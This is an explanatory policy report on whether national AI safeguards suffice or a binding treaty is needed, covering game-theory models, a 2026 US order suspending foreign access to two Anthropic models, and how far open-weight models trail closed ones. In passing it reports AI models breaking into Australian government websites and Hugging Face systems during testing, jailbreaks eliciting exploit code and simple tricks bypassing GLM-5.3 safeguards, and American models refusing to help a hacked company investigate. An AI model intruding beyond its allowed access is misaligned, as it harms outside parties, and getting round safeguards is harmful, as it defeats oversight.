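# National AI safeguards, a binding international framework, and the comparison with nuclear safeguards

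## The argument for binding international rules on AI

Governments, researchers and artificial intelligence (AI) companies disagree about whether national laws can make advanced AI safe enough or whether, because its effects cross borders, it needs rules that bind many states. Supporters of binding rules often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material in states that have agreed to inspections. Opponents reply that nobody could verify or enforce an AI treaty, and that it would slow innovation.

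The dispute is mostly about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a copy of them can run it on suitable computers. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, while others keep the weights on their own machines and sell access. Proposals for regulation often define which models they cover by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The host state is the state with jurisdiction over a developer or its computers, which for most frontier models is the United States or China.

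"Safeguards" means different things in AI policy and in the nuclear field. In a headline such as The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), it means protective measures of almost any kind. National AI safeguards are the laws, orders and testing arrangements by which one state (or the European Union) limits the risks of AI on its own authority. Nuclear safeguards are the IAEA's checks that a state has not diverted its declared material from peaceful use and that its declarations are complete. These checks help detect bomb-building but do not physically prevent it. A call for "AI safeguards like the nuclear ones" could therefore mean limits on AI or inspections, and a government might well accept one and refuse the other.

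### The argument in steps

Supporters put the case for binding rules in different ways, but most versions fit this reconstruction:

1. A frontier model can do serious harm in states other than its host state.
2. A host state and its developers pay the whole cost of its safeguards, while part of the benefit goes to people abroad.
3. A host state that acts alone will therefore choose weaker safeguards than all the affected states would choose together, and weaker still if it fears that rivals will overtake it.
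4. The other states cannot close the gap with their own laws, since they have little authority over a foreign developer and cannot stop copies of weights at the border.
5. Adequate safety therefore depends on limits that the host states accept jointly.
6. Each host state would gain by breaking those limits while the others kept them, so the limits must be binding, and someone must verify and enforce them.

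Step 1 is the least controversial. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023, quoted at the opening of *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), described many AI risks as "inherently international in nature". Step 3 is harder to defend. A state can choose less safety than the world would like and still choose enough, so the argument must explain what a host state gives up for safety and what it gains in return.

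*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, gives two reasons why researchers prefer international agreements to domestic regulation. The first is that harms from AI cross borders. The second is that verification will probably require international cooperation, because the supply chain for AI hardware is global. The second is a good point about how to run an agreement, but it gives no reason to have one, so the case rests mainly on the first.

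### Three meanings of "no borders"

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda by scientists from several countries, calls AI "a technology that does not respect borders". The phrase conflates at least three facts that call for different remedies.

An AI developer in one country can cause harm in another. In June 2026, models from the American company OpenAI accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation, according to the company's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* reported that the company did not alert Australia until September, and that two of its models also broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a site where AI developers store and share code. Because this kind of harm has a known source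 under one government's authority, no treaty is needed to address it. An American statute would cover it by regulating how developers test their agents (programs that carry out tasks online by themselves) or how soon they must warn foreign governments.

Model weights pose a different problem because a copy works as well as the original. Once a developer has published a model's weights, its host state cannot recall them. Weights that a developer keeps private can still be stolen. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper against racing to build artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), argues that sophisticated states may be able to steal them despite strict security, and notes that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. A host state has good reason to guard its own developers' weights, but it has much less say over how developers elsewhere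 guard theirs or what they publish.

Developers can also relocate to a state with laxer rules, or stay put and lose ground to competitors in one. The economist Scott Barrett describes a similar effect with pollution in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Countries that cut their emissions raise their own industry's costs, so production shifts to countries that have not, and emissions there rise. For AI, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points to institutions that favour stronger safeguards but fear losing an advantage to others that move faster. This sense of "no borders" best supports a treaty, because one state's caution can be partly self-defeating. However, the paper adds that coordination does not require identical regulation everywhere, only attention to the gaps.

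### When cross-border harm calls for a treaty

A small example with invented numbers shows why harm across borders is not enough to prove the case for binding rules. Two host states, A and B, each decide whether to keep or cut strict safety rules for their developers. A state that keeps the rules loses 3 units through slower development and lost sales, but the lower risk is worth 2 units to its own people and 2 to the people of the other state. In each cell, A's result comes first.

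| | B keeps its rules | B cuts its rules |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its rules** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A cuts its rules** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B keeps its rules, A gets 2 by cutting its own and 1 by keeping them. If B cuts its rules, A gets 0 by cutting and −1 by keeping. A does better by cutting whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both cut and get 0 when they could each have had 1. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a treaty that made both states keep their rules would leave both better off.

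Now suppose each state's rules are worth 4 units to its own people, perhaps because many of the people a model might harm live in the state that hosts it. Everything else stays the same.

| | B keeps its rules | B cuts its rules |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its rules** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A cuts its rules** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

A now does better by keeping its rules whatever B does (3 against 2, or 1 against 0), and so does B, so both stay careful without a treaty. The effect across the border is the same as before, since each state's rules are still worth 2 units to the other. The difference is in how a state's own gain from safety compares with its own cost. Let *a* be the gain at home, *s* the gain that spills over to the other state, and *c* the cost. A state cuts its rules if *c* is greater than *a*, and both states would gain from a joint promise if *c* is less than *a* + *s*, so a treaty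 is useful when *a* < *c* < *a* + *s*. If *c* is below that range, each state keeps its rules out of self-interest, and if *c* is above it, the states would rather have no rules.

A state that keeps some rules for its own sake may still provide much less safety than would suit everyone. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) argues that great powers may be what economists call a privileged group, with enough at stake to provide safety whatever others contribute, for instance by setting standards that mainly serve themselves. But the paper adds that if each great power decides alone, their competition may contribute to a race and reduce the benefit.

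The case for a binding treaty depends partly on how large governments think the danger is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a race game in which, each round, two unsafe players earn 2 points each and two safe players earn 1 each, while a lone unsafe player earns 2.4 and its safe rival 0.6. Unsafe play is better for everyone until the game adds a private risk that accumulates over the race. Two players who are safe throughout earn 59 points for every 68 earned by two who are unsafe, so the safe pair does better only if the maximum accumulated risk exceeds 9 in 68, or about 13 per cent. On these numbers, two governments that put the danger at 5 per cent have no dilemma for a treaty to solve, though they would have a serious one if they put it at 30 per cent.

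*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a prisoner's dilemma between states much faster. It defines each state's utility as its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the strength of the rivalry. If safety work slows a state down, the state does as little of it as it can. But the formula has no term for harm from AI, so the paper comes close to assuming this result. The dilemma also requires ψ to be greater than 1, meaning that each state minds its rival's gain more than it values an equal gain of its own. Otherwise, neither state loses by this measure when both speed up equally.

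Rivalry may matter in another way, by making caution more expensive for a state that is cautious alone. Take the second table again, but let the rules cost 5 units instead of 3 when the other state has cut its own. A state that keeps its rules alone now gets −1, so it will cut if it expects the other to cut, and keep them if it expects the other to keep them. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt, and *The Manhattan Trap* holds that a race to superintelligence has this form. Its payoffs are 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for a race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. (The printed table fits that description only if one takes the column player's number first. On the usual convention it would make restraint the better choice regardless.)

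The same paper gives an example of how distrust drives the result. In it, the United States estimates a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. By the same reasoning, any arrangement that credibly lowered the second figure below 10 per cent would lead the United States to hold back out of self-interest.

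The choice of game-theoretic model matters for treaty design. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which is about companies rather than states, notes that every adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, which is the easier of the two. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. These classifications are modelling choices, since nobody has measured the payoffs, and the US and Chinese governments may well disagree about them.

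### Weakest participant, sum of efforts, best single effort

So far this report has treated "safety" as one thing that a state has more or less of. Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods suggests a way to divide it. Public goods are things that everyone can enjoy without using them up and from which nobody can be excluded. Barrett sorts them by how the efforts of separate countries combine, and the AI examples below extend his scheme.

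For some public goods, the weakest participant determines the outcome. *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* gives the economist Jack Hirshleifer's classic example of an island ringed by dykes, where the lowest dyke sets the level of protection. Disease eradication works this way, and Barrett puts defence against bioterrorism in the same class, since a pathogen that escapes in one country threatens all the others. Preventing the spread of AI models that could help someone make such a pathogen would belong here too, because one open-weight release, or one theft from the least secure developer that has the weights, would be enough. The outcome depends on only a few states while few host developers that can build such a model, but it will depend on more as the cost of building one falls.

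Barrett doubts that a treaty is always the right tool for weakest-link goods, because they require every country to take part. Smallpox eradication relied on coordination and money more than on punishment. About $100 million in outside help contributed to a benefit of some $1.35 billion a year, and the last country to eliminate the disease had a strong interest in finishing the job. AI looks less favourable because the last state to permit risky releases might attract developers by holding out, in which case money and goodwill would not be enough.

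Other goods depend on the total effort, as with cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Preventing fraud, routine hacking and accidents with AI agents seems to be of this type, because each developer that takes more care reduces the number of incidents somewhat, and no single lax developer cancels out the others' efforts. National safeguards therefore help even when other states do nothing. Barrett's point about industry moving abroad also applies most directly to these cases.

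Finally, one good effort may be enough for everybody. Barrett's example is the polio vaccine, which Americans developed for their own purposes and the whole world went on to use. Methods for testing or controlling models could spread in the same way. The *Singapore Consensus* compares this kind of work to aviation safety, where Boeing and Airbus share information although they compete. But Blomquist and colleagues warn that some safety advances also advance capabilities, which makes states reluctant to share them. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's later book *Why Cooperate?*, observes that even goods of this type tend to be undersupplied, because each government would prefer that another paid. A voluntary method also protects only those who use it, so a best-effort success can still leave a weakest-link problem.

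The case for binding rules is therefore strongest for a fairly narrow set of dangers, where one developer's lapse could be catastrophic everywhere and the host state gains by tolerating the risk. It is much weaker for research and everyday misuse.

### Binding, verified and enforced

Step 6 of the argument requires binding rules, verification and enforcement. A rule is binding if it creates an obligation under international law. Verification means finding out whether a party is keeping the rule, and enforcement means imposing consequences on a party that is not. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* cites the legal principle, codified in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, that every treaty in force binds its parties and that they must perform it in good faith. The Convention does not make this obligation depend on inspections or penalties. An AI treaty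 could therefore be binding even if nobody could check compliance, though it might still be worth little. The common objection that such a treaty "could not be binding" confuses whether a rule is binding with whether it can be verified.

Barrett's chapter contains examples of each gap. The International Health Regulations bound China when severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) broke out, but they required reports of only plague, cholera and yellow fever, so China had no legal obligation to report the new disease. The eurozone had agreed limits on government borrowing and a mechanism to punish breaches, but the mechanism broke down when governments challenged it in late 2003 because the threat of punishment was not credible. By contrast, the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals restricted trade with countries that stayed out and compensated poorer ones that joined. Anomaly accepts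 that these incentives mattered, but adds that the protocol was far less costly to obey than a climate treaty because cheap substitutes for the chemicals existed. Frontier AI models have no comparably cheap substitute.

Barrett (1999) argues that in a prisoner's dilemma, an international system with no central authority may be unable to sustain the outcome that is best for all. Barrett (2016) calls the system "very bad at enforcement" and "very good at coordination". In a 2006 chapter, he argues that between two countries, the threat to stop complying if the other does is often both severe and credible, whereas in a large group the remaining members may carry on regardless, as they did with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change after the United States declined to ratify it. An AI agreement between two host states might therefore enforce itself more easily than a worldwide one, but only if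 each state learned of a breach in time to respond. In a trust dilemma, that knowledge may be nearly all the parties need, while in a prisoner's dilemma they also need a penalty.

### Who wants what

The demand for binding rules comes largely from states that use frontier models but do not host their developers. In September 2026, the leaders of more than 20 countries called for international oversight in a non-binding statement (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Some developers also want global rules. Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, a Greek summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, says that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told the United Nations that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed an international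 ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations development official, argues that frontier AI affects people everywhere, while a single national administration decides who gets access to it. As a first step, however, he proposes only a small UN evaluation unit that would work with developers by voluntary agreement.

The United States government is the most important defender of the view that national measures suffice. President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). He said the United States would watch the technology closely while keeping its lead safely and responsibly. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, spoke against constraining AI through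 new global governance structures. Two different beliefs could support this position. One is that the United States has enough reason of its own to keep its models safe, as in the second table. The other is that strict limits do everyone more harm than good. Trump's promise to encourage AI and "not rein it in" sounds closer to the second.

Others, including the American government, look for cooperation short of a treaty. In September 2026 Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thought an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* identifies shared protocols and research into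 verification as suitable areas, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) would give the UN's scientific panel on AI a coordinating role. Such measures suit the coordination problems and the best-effort goods, and they might build some of the trust that a stag hunt requires, but they offer little protection against a state that gains by cheating. Even a hotline depends on prior agreement about details. The investor Stephen Wu asked what would count as an "incident" for the US-China channel (a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion, a market crash) and who would be at each end of the line.

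## The United States suspends foreign access to two Anthropic models

The American view that national measures suffice was tested in June 2026, when the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to the two newest models from Anthropic, a San Francisco developer. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic says is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, its cyber-defence programme.

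### Eighteen days

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), he barred every foreign national from using either model, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody, including Americans.

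Access came back in stages, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out.

| Date (2026) | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Project Glasswing partners | The public, worldwide |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | US organisations that the government had approved | No customers |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls; talks continue on access for other Glasswing partners | Commerce withdraws the controls |
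| 1 July | Anthropic announces that access is restored | The public, worldwide |

On 26 June, the approved group consisted of more than 100 American institutions, according to the *Washington Examiner*'s *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). Lutnick called them "trusted partners" and kept the right to change the terms. Foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic could also use Mythos 5. For the next few days, a foreign engineer at an approved American company therefore had better access than a hospital or power company abroad that needed the model to defend its systems.

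9to5Mac reported that Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with officials on protocols for future releases. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power to help them.

### The legal power and the stated reason

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce often sends such letters about chip equipment bound for particular customers in China, but had never sent one this broad. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), gives the two grounds that Lutnick cited:

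- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Both grounds for the order look weak. The second concerns particular countries, yet Lutnick required a licence for every foreigner in the world. It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything, since a customer abroad sends text to the company's computers and gets text back, and the model's weights do not leave those computers. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give the department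 authority over remote access, which it seems to have assumed it already had. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also questioned the procedure. In a letter published by Representative Liccardo's office (2026), *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, they asked whether Commerce had skipped the consultation and public notice that the 2018 act requires. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the controls had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce withdrew the controls after 18 days, so the episode is weak evidence that a longer ban would survive in court.

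The official reason is unclear. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), based on a copy of the letter, reports that Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Bloomberg's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, also based on a copy, says that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Most likely, he named the category of risk that the law requires but offered no evidence for it.

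Anthropic believed a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, had led to the suspension. Researchers at Amazon had used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models, and all of them completed it, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. If the result is right, foreign spies who lost access to Fable 5 could still get from other models anything this jailbreak would have given them.

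The government may have had better reasons. The *Washington Examiner* attributes the order to concern that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, and a press article on the website of Representative Liccardo's office says officials were uneasy about a South Korean telecommunications company to which Anthropic had given access. Misuse of Mythos would be more serious than a narrow jailbreak of Fable 5, because Mythos has fewer safeguards. Kessler told the committee only that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model".

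### Voluntary reviews, federal testing and state laws

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump had taken the opposite approach by signing *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which directed federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. A developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability. By its own terms, this part of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

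In practice, developers have good reason to treat the reviews as compulsory. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that what happened to Anthropic is an implicit threat to every other developer. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, also describes the arrangement as involuntary licensing in *What Should Be Done* (2026). When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward, he replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal".

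Outsiders cannot judge how good the reviews are. The administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer would matter to Britain, whose AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Passing a review also does not guarantee that a model will stay available. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release before Commerce blocked it three days after launch.

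Much of the testing falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department that began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. Its researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards during the June talks and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that in November the unit had a new name (the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had also stopped publishing its research, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

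The administration relies on a voluntary accord to govern the companies' own conduct. On 29 September Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the one-page document, which covers internal controls and outside audits (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Sanger, in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (2026), finds it very close to the pledges Biden obtained in 2023. One addition is that the companies will embed outside experts, modelled on IAEA inspectors, who can raise the alarm. At a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord sets no legal penalty for missing either date.

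Two states have gone further and imposed legal duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 2027. Both laws carry fines, but neither requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. The laws may not last in their present form. Lathrop GPM notes in *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* (2026) that Trump signed an order in December 2025 aimed at federal pre-emption of state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Congress would have to override the laws or a court strike them down.

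Several federal bills would strengthen the national arrangements. One of them, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require transparency, independent audits and security testing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it does so through a fair and transparent process set by statute.

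### The case that host states can manage alone

Kessler's remark about tools summarizes a serious argument against a treaty. A host state can already question a developer's staff, test its models and prosecute it, and an international body would struggle to obtain these powers. Lutnick's letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic thought the order was mistaken but complied within hours. It could do so because it had kept the weights to itself, so it could withdraw the models by refusing requests to its own computers and those of its cloud partners.

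Few governments need such powers at present. The United States and China control roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). The Center for American Progress identifies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders among developers, and the US government has authority over all three. On this view, one or two governments can restrain almost every frontier model, and a negotiation among the other 190 or so would cause delay and add little control.

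That seems right, but the June order applied only within American jurisdiction. Users abroad who lost Fable 5 could still turn to Kimi K2.7, though the United States also tries to slow foreign developers by limiting chip exports. The order also dealt with who may use a model, and some of the worst incidents of 2026 did not involve a customer. For example, a ban on foreign users would not have prevented the intrusions into Australian government websites, which came from OpenAI's own testing. Washington could regulate internal testing, so this is a gap in American policy more than a limit on what a host state can do.

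It is harder to tell whether a host state will keep using its powers when doing so loses its companies business. In a letter that Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) published in August, five Democratic senators argued that unpredictable restrictions push American and foreign customers towards Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the suspension. They also cited a company that OpenAI's models had hacked, which had to investigate the breach with a Chinese model because American ones refused to help. The senators wanted clearer rules, which would prevent some of this loss. But strict rules would still give customers a reason to leave, even if they were clear, and this pressure is behind step 3 of the argument for a treaty.

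The choice of targets also suggests that American safety took priority. Lutnick acted against a danger to American national security, and when he relaxed the order, he let American institutions defend themselves first. Other countries probably gained something if the order kept a hacking tool from hostile services, but American officials did not have to weigh those countries' interests. Accascina asks why only Britain and the United States should have the assurance that comes from testing frontier models, while 191 other countries must do without it.

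Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in Persuasion that export controls and pre-release reviews cannot deal with superintelligence. He wants the United States to ban its development at home and then seek an international prohibition. He also says that no country has an interest in building superintelligence or in letting others build it. If every government believed that, each would ban it without being asked, and a treaty would mostly reassure governments that the others were doing the same. His case for a binding ban is therefore stronger if some governments disagree with him about the danger.

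### The European complaint

European politicians reacted to the suspension with alarm. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. The French AI and Digital Council wrote in *Dependence Day?* (2026) that the American "kill switch" was no longer a hypothesis. They all objected that a foreign government could take away, overnight and without consulting anyone, something their countries had come to rely on. None of them complained that American models were too dangerous.

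A treaty could in principle address that complaint, for instance by obliging host states to consult others before suspending access. Most of the Europeans Nolan quotes wanted their own models and computers instead. On 3 June, the European Commission had proposed tripling the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The proposal was part of a package aiming for €422 billion of investment over a decade, but the Commission had not settled who would pay. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, suggested pooling computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford also favoured alliances, but doubted that Europe should join an all-out race to close a gap of a few percentage points. She preferred smaller models that need less electricity.

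The case for leaving matters to host states depends on there being so few of them, and these plans could increase their number. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to reduce their dependence later. If the allies succeed, the United States will be able to switch off a smaller share of the world's frontier models, and more governments will have their own developers to protect. Success is probably some years away. In June the EU's strongest developer, the French company Mistral, still trailed its American rivals, and high energy costs and scarce capital were holding back new data centres.

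## Chinese open-weight models and American chip controls

The Chinese models that foreign users could turn to during the June suspension have since improved. On 4 November 2026 the Beijing developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an upgrade of its Kimi K3. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the licence lets people use, modify and redistribute the model, but a company that sells it as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot.

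The model has about 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights), which makes it far too big for a home computer. But a foreign intelligence service, the kind of user that worried Lutnick, could easily run it on its own servers. Critics of purely national measures have this kind of leak in mind. How much it matters depends on how long open-weight models take to catch up with the closed models that a host state can restrict.

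### How much time a restriction buys

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind closed models. He uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, he measures the time between the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high and the day the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had grown daily to 93 days. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

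The 64-day lag is the more useful figure for judging a restriction. If a government had barred foreigners from Fable 5.1 when it came out at the start of September, they could have downloaded a model with the same score on 4 November. From then on, the ban would have denied them nothing that the index measures. Kimi K3.1 Pro also outscores Fable 5, so if Lutnick's order had stayed in force, it would have lost much of its purpose within five months. The lag is therefore roughly the longest that a restriction on closed models alone can keep foreigners from a model with the same score. This assumes that the ban would not change when the open-weight developer finished its model. If the developer trains on the closed model's answers, a ban might delay the open-weight model too.

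The lag is longer in hacking, which concerned Lutnick more than general ability. The research group Epoch AI combines cybersecurity tests into a separate index. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses that index to compare the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Zhipu, with earlier closed models. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a score of 160 for GLM-5.3, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April, has 165. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

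Epoch counted back from October, but GLM-5.3 was already out by mid-September, when CAISI published an assessment of it. The lag in hacking was about five months if counted from release, as Raschka's 64 days are. Epoch's estimate also predates the publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

Other measurements give a similar range, all under a year. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, finds a gap of four to seven months in hacking for two Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months where the test data is public and eight to ten months where it is private. Developers may be tuning their models, deliberately or not, to the public tests. If so, headline figures such as Raschka's could make open-weight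 models look closer to the frontier than they are.

A lead of a few months can still be valuable if somebody uses it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) by itself. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time, while the same tricks failed against Claude models with safeguards.

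Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so it has an interest in this comparison, but Epoch's own experiment supports the point about capability. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how GLM-5.3 studied Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users and built working exploits for six versions, at about $1,000 each. Defenders who had spent the preceding months finding and fixing flaws were presumably better off. But for its first two weeks, the June suspension kept Mythos 5 from defenders too, which wasted part of whatever lead the suspension protected.

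Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that whether to restrict such models no longer mattered. On Epoch's scores this was premature, since even GLM-5.3 remained slightly behind Mythos Preview in October, but he was early by months at most.

### Moonshot removes hacking material

Moonshot saw its model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities rise steadily during training. The company traced the rise to security-related training data and security practice tasks. It removed both before publishing the weights and kept the general coding tasks, so the released model was worse at hacking than it could have been.

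In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) explains how the company then measured the difference. In each task, the model received a program, its source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The programs included the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that much of the internet runs on. In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) gives results for two other open-weight models on the same test.

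| Open-weight model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal (unreleased) | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but it undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. The model still solves four in five of these tasks, which makes it a serious hacking tool. Without the removal, it would have been better at hacking than DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. As released, it offered little on this measure to attackers who already had V4.1-Flash. Moonshot's own promise is weaker than that. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* quotes its aim of not extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which closed models set.

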